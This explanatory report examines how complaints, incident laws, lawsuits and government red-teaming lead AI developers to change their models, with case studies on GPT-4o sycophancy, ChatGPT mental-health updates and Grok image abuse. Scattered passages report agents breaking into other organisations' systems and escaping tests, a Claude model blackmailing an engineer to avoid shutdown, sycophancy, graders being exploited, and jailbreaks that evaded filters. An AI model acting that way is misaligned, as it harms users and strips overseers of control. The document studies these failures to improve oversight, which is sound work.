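| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the companies concerned | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |

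According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the general complaint tool covers most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. A parent could therefore use it to complain about the ChatGPT app, but only about a breach of the rules for AI systems. An academic or journalist who pays for API access but hasn't built a product cannot formally complain that a developer broke Articles 53 to 55. They could still send their evidence to the AI Office informally, or give it to a downstream provider willing to complain.

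Complaining is also a commercial risk for the clinic. PPC Land points out that the clinic would be making a named complaint against a company whose model it depends on. The developer can see the file when it defends itself, so the Commission's promise to treat complaints confidentially won't keep the clinic's identity from the developer. The Commission also keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing the file.

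No complaint through the downstream channel has become public so far. Because complaints are confidential, this doesn't prove that nobody has made one.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model developers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked how developers handle safety recommendations from outsiders, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Testers usually can't see what companies do with their reports, so the answers would be valuable if the Commission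 published them.

The best-known investigation concerns AI agents. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating both developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

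Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers apply when a model causes harm before its release. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. The dispute wouldn't affect the clinic, which uses a model that is already on sale. But officials can't rely on developers to report every incident. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

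A Commission spokesperson warned on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission hasn't announced any such action. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size may be slow to reach a complaint about tablets when it also has to deal with agents breaking into other companies.

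The EU can also act against a chat app under its separate law on digital services. On August 31, it made ChatGPT the first chatbot on a list of services that must follow stricter safety rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Those rules may help people who use the app, but not the clinic's patients.

### Incident reporting in the United States

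California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Members of the public can also report incidents. According to the text published by CounselStack, a report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

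Few outside findings would qualify. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Harm to a patient who takes a double dose because of an ordinary bad answer would fall far below that threshold.

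California decided that even the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

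SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which gives outsiders another way to apply pressure. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this may have broken the law. The group could make its case by comparing public documents, without testing a model.

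New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's emergency office must send legislators its first report by January 1, 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public has little evidence of how often anyone uses the reporting system.

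### Lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue over harms much too small for SB 53 to cover. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

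Evidence from API tests could be more useful in a case about misleading advertising than in an EU complaint. If a company advertises its model as safe for medical questions, a careful test that finds frequent bad advice helps show the claim is misleading. If the advertisement is about the app, the tester should test the app too.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Families who sue after a death typically argue that the company designed a dangerous product or failed to warn people about it. They have to show that the product contributed to that particular death, so they need the person's chat records more than a failure rate. A repeatable test can still support their case by showing that the replies weren't a rare accident.

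A court can order a company to hand over internal emails, test results and safety records that API customers cannot get. This takes time, though, and a settlement may keep the documents private. Companies can also change their products long before a judge rules.

### ChatGPT's parental controls

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in its court response that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

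| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| August 4 | OpenAI says it is working with doctors to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress |
| August 26 | The Raines sue. The same day, OpenAI says that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and promises parental controls |
| September 2 | OpenAI says the controls will arrive within a month |
| September 11 | The US Federal Trade Commission asks OpenAI and six other companies how their chatbots affect children |
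| September 16 | Matthew Raine testifies to the US Senate. OpenAI says it is building a system to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | OpenAI launches the parental controls |
| October 27 | OpenAI publishes test results for an updated version of GPT-5 |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI announces the wider release of age prediction |

The parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off memory, voice and image generation. Parents may also get an alert if OpenAI's reviewers think the teenager is in serious distress. These changes to the product don't require new model weights, and they don't protect someone who uses an assistant that another company has built through the API.

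The October update changed the model. OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that the new version gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. The reported improvement fits the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues measured in the model behind `gpt-5-chat-latest` between August and October, though they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

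OpenAI said in its August 26 post that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had persuaded it to share its plans then. In September, it said that the work was already under way. The lawsuit seems to have affected when OpenAI announced the changes, but the company hasn't said whether it would have built parental controls without the lawsuit.

The suit probably made the controls a higher priority, since OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and launched them five weeks later. The evidence that the suit led to the model update is weaker, because OpenAI had announced work on distress three weeks before the suit, and politicians, regulators and journalists were pressing the company at the same time.

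### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Some of the images showed children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so researchers and journalists could count them without special access. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

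| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2, 2026 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors, and India demands action from X |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok |
| January 9 | X limits requests for images in replies to Grok to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
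| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation. X says it will stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X |

The restriction to subscribers changed who could use part of the product, but Grok was still just as able to create the images, and non-subscribers could still edit images elsewhere in X and in Grok's own app. The January 14 measures covered subscribers too, and X also said it would block the generation of such images of real people in places where they are illegal. X referred only to "technological measures", so outsiders can't tell whether xAI retrained the model or added a filter. However, a block that depends on the user's location is almost certainly a change to the product rather than the model.

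Reuters reporters tested the restrictions by giving Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%), even though many of the prompts said that the person hadn't consented. In late January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). With so few requests, chance could explain the drop, but the results show that Grok could still make these images after X announced the restrictions.

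The evidence that outside pressure caused the change is stronger here than in OpenAI's case. X tied part of its restriction to local law, so the law plainly influenced the design, and X tightened its rules twice in a week as governments intervened. It is less clear which government had the most influence. California announced its investigation on the same day as the second restriction, but X may have prepared that change earlier.

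The EU has since changed its law as well, through the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the date the ban takes effect. Showing that a system produces these images comes much closer to showing a breach of the law than showing that it gives bad medical advice does.

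### Does publicity favour the wrong problems?

A death or a shocking image attracts more attention than a failure rate of 1.2%. Public pressure may therefore lead companies to work on rare, vivid failures while more common ones continue. It may also favour victims who speak English, have a lawyer or can tell their story to a newspaper. A company under pressure also has a reason to choose a change it can announce quickly, such as a new settings page, even if a slower change to the model would protect more people.

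The two cases only partly support this objection. A few vivid stories drew attention to each problem, but both problems affected many more people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Grok's images numbered in the millions.

Supporters of publicity can also point out that quieter warnings often had no visible result. The Midas Project says it and other groups warned in August 2025 that people could use xAI's image generator to make people in photographs appear undressed. The restrictions came five months later, after people had done so. In the case Piao and colleagues describe, most of the companies that received a private warning about hidden characters didn't fix the problem at the time.

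This evidence is biased toward private reports that failed, because when one works, the developer may fix the problem without telling anyone. A tester can reasonably start with a private report and a planned publication date, then go public if nothing changes. To avoid misleading readers, the tester should publish the model's failure rate alongside the most alarming transcript.

Unless a patient is badly hurt, the clinic's problem would still be hard to publicise, and there would probably be no one to sue. If clinics pooled their records, they would have a better story for a newspaper and much stronger evidence for the AI Office.

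## What does a developer change when it acts on a finding?

A developer can respond to a finding by changing the model's weights, the software around the model, or the written policy for how the model should behave. These changes can take from hours to months. The quick ones often leave the fault in the model, and even new training may correct only the reported cases.

### Inside the company

Suppose the clinic reports that 20 of its 200 test replies about missed tablets recommended a double dose. An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure by sending the same queries, with the clinic's system prompt, to the same snapshot. The engineer can also switch off the filters, read the full chain of thought and try earlier versions of the model, which the clinic could not do. If the previous version answers correctly, the latest update probably caused the problem.

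Staff then judge how serious the finding is, which depends on how much harm a bad reply can do, how often the model gives one and how many people ask. The clinic can estimate only the first two, but the developer can estimate the third by searching its own traffic for similar questions. If it finds 50,000 a day and 1% get dangerous advice, the model is giving 500 dangerous replies a day.

The clinic's queries cover one kind of tablet, so the developer also needs a larger test set, with queries about other medicines, in other languages and from patients who explain themselves badly. Doctors have to decide what counts as a bad reply, because the right advice about a missed dose differs between drugs.

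Two companies have published outlines of how they act on a finding. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists five steps: define the problem, start measuring it, check the definitions with outside experts, reduce the risk through training or product changes, and keep measuring. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's process, which puts more emphasis on the cause. Staff form a theory about what is producing the behaviour and test it. If they suspect one set of training exercises, for example, they can train one copy of the model with it and another without it. They then look for a remedy that works on a test kept separate from the training data, apply it in a full-scale training run, and watch for unexpected effects.

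### The possible changes, from shallow to deep

The table starts with changes that do not alter the model and ends with removing it. The times come from different problems, so they give only a rough idea of how long each kind of change takes.

| Change | What it alters | A documented time |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions in the developer's own app | The night OpenAI decided that its April 2025 update was a problem |
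| Filter, routing or other software | What reaches the model or the user, and which model replies | One business day for two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
| Product feature | Who can use the product, and how | 34 days from promise to launch for ChatGPT's parental controls |
| Rollback | The whole model, by returning to an earlier version | About 24 hours for GPT-4o |
| New post-training | The weights | At least 60 days for ChatGPT's mental-health update |
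| Behaviour policy | The standard for later training and tests | OpenAI gave no separate time for its 2025 change |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model at all | Normally at least six months' notice for OpenAI's API customers |

A developer can edit a system prompt quickly because the change doesn't require retraining the model. But a correction to ChatGPT's prompt would not help the clinic's patients, because the clinic's assistant has its own prompt. A filter can protect them if the developer also applies it to API traffic.

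A rollback changes the model's weights, and it is fast because the older weights already exist. It works only if the older version behaved better, so it would not help if every version of the model has recommended double doses. It also removes any improvements in the newer version.

A new policy affects every later model, but only if staff train and test those models against it. Withdrawing a model is the only change certain to stop its bad replies, but it also stops the good ones.

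### Turning a complaint into training data

To correct the weights, the developer has to turn the clinic's complaint into something a model can learn from. The simplest way is to have experts write good answers. Doctors might answer 500 questions about missed doses, and the developer would train the model to imitate their answers. This works best when the doctors agree on what a good answer is.

People can also compare answers, which is usually quicker than writing them. The model writes two replies to the same question and a nurse picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score. In the usual method, if two replies have scores a and b, the chance that a person prefers the first is:

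1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If nurses choose the cautious reply nine times out of ten, the cautious reply's score should be about 2.2 higher than the other's. The developer then uses the scores in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many replies and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward can also come from an automatic grader, a language model with written rules for judging replies. It can mark far more replies than nurses can, but the model being trained will learn to exploit its mistakes. If the grader approves any reply that mentions a pharmacist, the model may learn to recommend a double dose and then add "check with your pharmacist".

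Developers usually combine several rewards, and the balance between them matters. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. Specialists give a frank reply 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 4 and 9. If w is the weight on users' approval, the total reward is:

(1 − w) × specialists' score + w × users' score

With w at 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. With w at 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. Nobody's opinion of either reply has changed, but the developer is now training the model to flatter. OpenAI thinks a shift of this kind helped cause its best-known failure.

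### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. It intended the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT started praising almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

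The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what those checks were and why they failed:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets | The results generally looked good, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style |
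| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between its experts' unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

Part of the cause was a reward OpenAI had added based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. This data can help a model learn from complaints, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also often approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together the changes had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

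The A/B test was particularly poor at catching this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on it.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The sycophantic version was in wide use for about four days.

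Outsiders could see only part of the repair. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two. That comparison could show which instructions had changed, but not that OpenAI had added a new reward in training. The public learned about the reward when OpenAI published its explanation on May 2.

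The episode also showed that a written policy does little without a matching test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor "personality" block a release, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and said it would announce even small changes to ChatGPT's models along with their known limitations.

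### OpenAI's mental-health update

The update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 took much longer because OpenAI wanted behaviour that no earlier version had. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like in these conversations, then used them to train and evaluate the model.

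More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors contributed. Some wrote ideal replies, some analysed or rated the model's replies, and others advised on the general approach. OpenAI also changed the product by expanding access to crisis hotlines, moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and suggesting breaks during long sessions.

To estimate how many people were affected, OpenAI searched its traffic for signs of distress. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. These estimates are rough because such conversations are so rare that OpenAI had to accept false alarms to find enough real cases.

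OpenAI reported three measures of improvement:

| Subject | Fall in bad replies in real use | Good replies on automated tests, August → October | Fall in bad replies in clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The first two columns of results compare the October model with the GPT-5 version of August 15. The clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, so their smaller figures don't necessarily mean they saw less improvement. For suicide and self-harm, the fall measured in real use also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI added.

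The model very probably did improve, since all three measures show improvement and clinicians read more than 1,800 replies. The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are good for checking whether old faults have gone, but they make the older model look worse than it was in ordinary use and may miss new faults in its replacement. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies.

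OpenAI checked for side effects by running its usual tests on both versions. The October model did better on most tests for disallowed content and resisted known jailbreaks slightly more often. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of questions on which it invented an answer rose from 49% to 52%. A company might reasonably accept this loss in exchange for better replies to people in crisis, but a deployer that used the model to look up facts would have got slightly less reliable answers.

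The addendum doesn't report how often the new model refused harmless requests. Its main measure checks only whether a reply contains disallowed material, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. When OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that emerge gradually, it did check ordinary conversations. It found that replies remained broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference between versions with and without the summaries.

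OpenAI also used the work to revise its Model Spec and its standard tests for future models. The revised Model Spec says that models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming delusions. OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the tests, so a later model that handles these conversations badly should fail an internal test before release.

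### Fixes that companies credit to government testers

Repairs can be much faster when a report concerns a specific security flaw. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that, when combined with an attack on the model, let it take control of the computer during a session and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

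Britain's AISI spent longer on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, it attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's software and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies. OpenAI also further trained some of its classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous content) on the weaknesses AISI had found. OpenAI does not give repair times for individual reports.

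By the end, AISI could still get past the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. OpenAI had exempted the testers from its usual bans, but an ordinary attacker who set off as many alarms would probably have lost their account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters around Claude. Anthropic patched several weaknesses one at a time. But when the testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the filters, Anthropic judged that a patch would stop only that version of the attack, so it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class. Anthropic doesn't say how long any of the repairs took.

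Both governments have endorsed these accounts. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work, and UK AISI says the companies' posts show how the partners find and fix vulnerabilities. But both agencies refer readers to the companies for details, so most public evidence about the fixes comes from the companies that made them.

The clinic shouldn't expect developers to act on its report as quickly. The institutes had unreleased prototypes, confidential documents and regular contact with engineers. Most of their findings also concerned software and filters, which developers can fix without changing what the main model has learned.

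### Why a fix may cover only the reported cases

A model trained on the clinic's queries may pass a retest on them but still fail for other patients. Training generalises when it also works on new kinds of cases.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic have the clearest evidence on why a repair might not generalise. They studied "agentic misalignment", the tendency of AI agents to take harmful actions when facing a dilemma. In one fictional test, an agent learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

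The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. An agent that could read and send emails was in an unfamiliar situation and seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including stories about dangerous AI.

To fix the problem, the researchers first generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept the ones in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This had surprisingly little effect, but the training worked much better when the model's replies also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well. The researchers then tried a very different set of examples, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

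| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

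The last two rows show the same result on the tests, but the two models differed in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audits. The model trained to give advice did better, although it had learned from less than a twentieth as much text. The reasons given in the advice seem to have mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misalignment rate was 19%.

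Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 with the newer methods and released it in November 2025, six months after the Claude 4 models that prompted the work.

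Narrow training also makes the test less informative. Once a developer has trained a model on cases like the blackmail scenario, a good score is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves in general, and the developer may miss the remaining problem.

Kutasov and colleagues still think narrow training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. Whether the clinic's problem is narrow depends on its cause. If the model has learned one wrong fact about one drug, a few corrected examples may be enough. If it tends to give anxious patients whatever answer sounds reassuring, the developer has to correct that tendency across many subjects. The experiments were about ethical dilemmas, so they don't show that teaching reasons would work equally well for medical advice.

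Removing bad examples from the training data may not work either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in the same kind of fictional test and confusion about the date. They traced these two traits largely to the "teacher" model that wrote replies for Gemini's training. For some small sets of prompts, the traits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the replies, but not when the researchers dropped the prompts. They don't know exactly which features of the remaining data carry the behaviour.

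A developer also can't assume that the examples that repaired one model will repair the next, because the same fine-tuning can affect two models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had differed.

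Researchers disagree about how well training on documents carries over to real use. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. In related experiments, the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on documents about aligned AI behaved about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two teams used different models, documents and tests, any of which might explain the difference.

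The most encouraging results come from problems that researchers can already measure well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents improved several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

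These agents had public tests to work with from the start. For dosing advice, the developer might first have to build several tests, which is one reason a large, varied set of failures is more useful than a single alarming transcript.

Even so, Anthropic still regards generalisation as an unsolved problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now spends more of its time investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. If the team can identify a cause directly, Anthropic will have to guess less about which training examples might remove the behaviour.

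### Reasons for declining a change

A developer may accept that a finding is correct and still decide not to change the model. One good reason is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Suppose a model answers a million questions about medicines a day and gives harmful advice in 0.1% of its replies, or 1,000 times. Suppose also that new training would halve that number but make the model refuse 2% of the harmless questions. The training would prevent 500 harmful replies a day but cause nearly 20,000 unnecessary refusals, or about 40 for each harmful reply prevented.

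Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the bad replies are and what people do after a refusal. Refusing does little harm if they call a pharmacist, but the change could do more harm than good if they guess the dose. A developer can't settle this by counting replies, and it rarely sees what users do next.

Users also need different things from the same model. A hospital nurse may need to know the maximum safe dose of a drug, while a suicidal person may ask the same question in the same words. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly said that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The developer can let deployers set stricter rules through their system prompts, which suits the hospital but doesn't help someone using the app alone.

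Finally, the developer may consider the failure rate acceptable. OpenAI released its October update even though 9% of replies in the difficult suicide and self-harm tests still fell short. This was reasonable, because the model it replaced had failed 23% of the time and delay would have left people with the worse one. But OpenAI did not say what failure rate would have been too high. Without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell whether a developer is applying a consistent standard or has decided that a repair would cost too much.

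A developer that won't change the model can still tell deployers about the weakness, so that they can add their own protections.

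## How often do outside findings lead to a change, and does it last?

In a count published in November 2026, about one serious finding in seven had a documented response. To learn how often outside testing leads to a change, researchers have to start with the findings and look for a response to each one, because the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic credit to government testers are successes the companies chose to publicise.

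### Counting the responses

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, and three colleagues collected 449 reports on advanced models for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026. From the 1,120 distinct findings in them, the team kept 211 that were adverse, rested on evidence about an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

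Of the 211 findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the outside finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

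These figures show that the public can rarely trace a change to an outside finding. It doesn't follow that companies ignored 86% of serious findings, because a company may fix a problem without crediting anyone. For its October 2025 mental-health update, for example, OpenAI credits the clinicians it worked with, so an outsider who had reported the same problem would have no response to cite. Evaluators also report some flaws privately, and those the company fixes quickly may never appear in a published report.

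Silent fixes could overturn the result, but at least 65 of the 154 findings would need to have led to one for most serious findings to have had a response. Nobody outside the companies can check whether that happened.

Timing probably matters less. A finding from August 2026 had only about three months to get a response before the count came out, and ChatGPT's mental-health update took at least 60 days. But even if 50 of the 154 findings were too recent to judge, 81% of the rest would still have no response.

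Findings that didn't require a change are harder to account for. For example, a tester might show that a model can explain part of a dangerous procedure when the developer already filters out such answers. The criteria for significant risk should have removed many weak findings, but experts can still disagree about what response would be proportionate.

The count could also overstate how often outside findings lead companies to make effective changes. A developer may credit an evaluator for a fix it had already planned, and announcing a fix doesn't prove that it worked.

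The count would probably leave out the health charity's problem, because safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, not bad advice about medicines. It also leaves out reports by journalists and consumer groups, which may be better at getting a visible change. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of earlier audits, found that academic audits tended to bring the most observable changes when they publicly named a company and the press, activists or regulators took up the results.

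The Belfer Center team recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. If companies had to respond publicly to every serious finding, anyone later counting the changes could distinguish fixes that would otherwise have gone unannounced from cases where the company did nothing.

### An audit with a comparison group

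Researchers can't tell from a count of responses what companies would have done without the finding. To estimate that, they need to compare the companies an audit named with similar ones it didn't. An audit of face-analysis services, from before today's chatbots, allowed this comparison.

In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guessed whether a face in a photograph was male or female. They used the services' APIs as any customer would. All three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

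That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the first audit's test and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is a service's error rate for the group it handled worst minus its error rate for the group it handled best, in percentage points.

| Service | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
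|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018, the results for Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, looked like those of the named companies before the audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have done about as well as the named companies by then. The named companies also improved most where the audit had found the worst errors, with error rates for darker-skinned women falling by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

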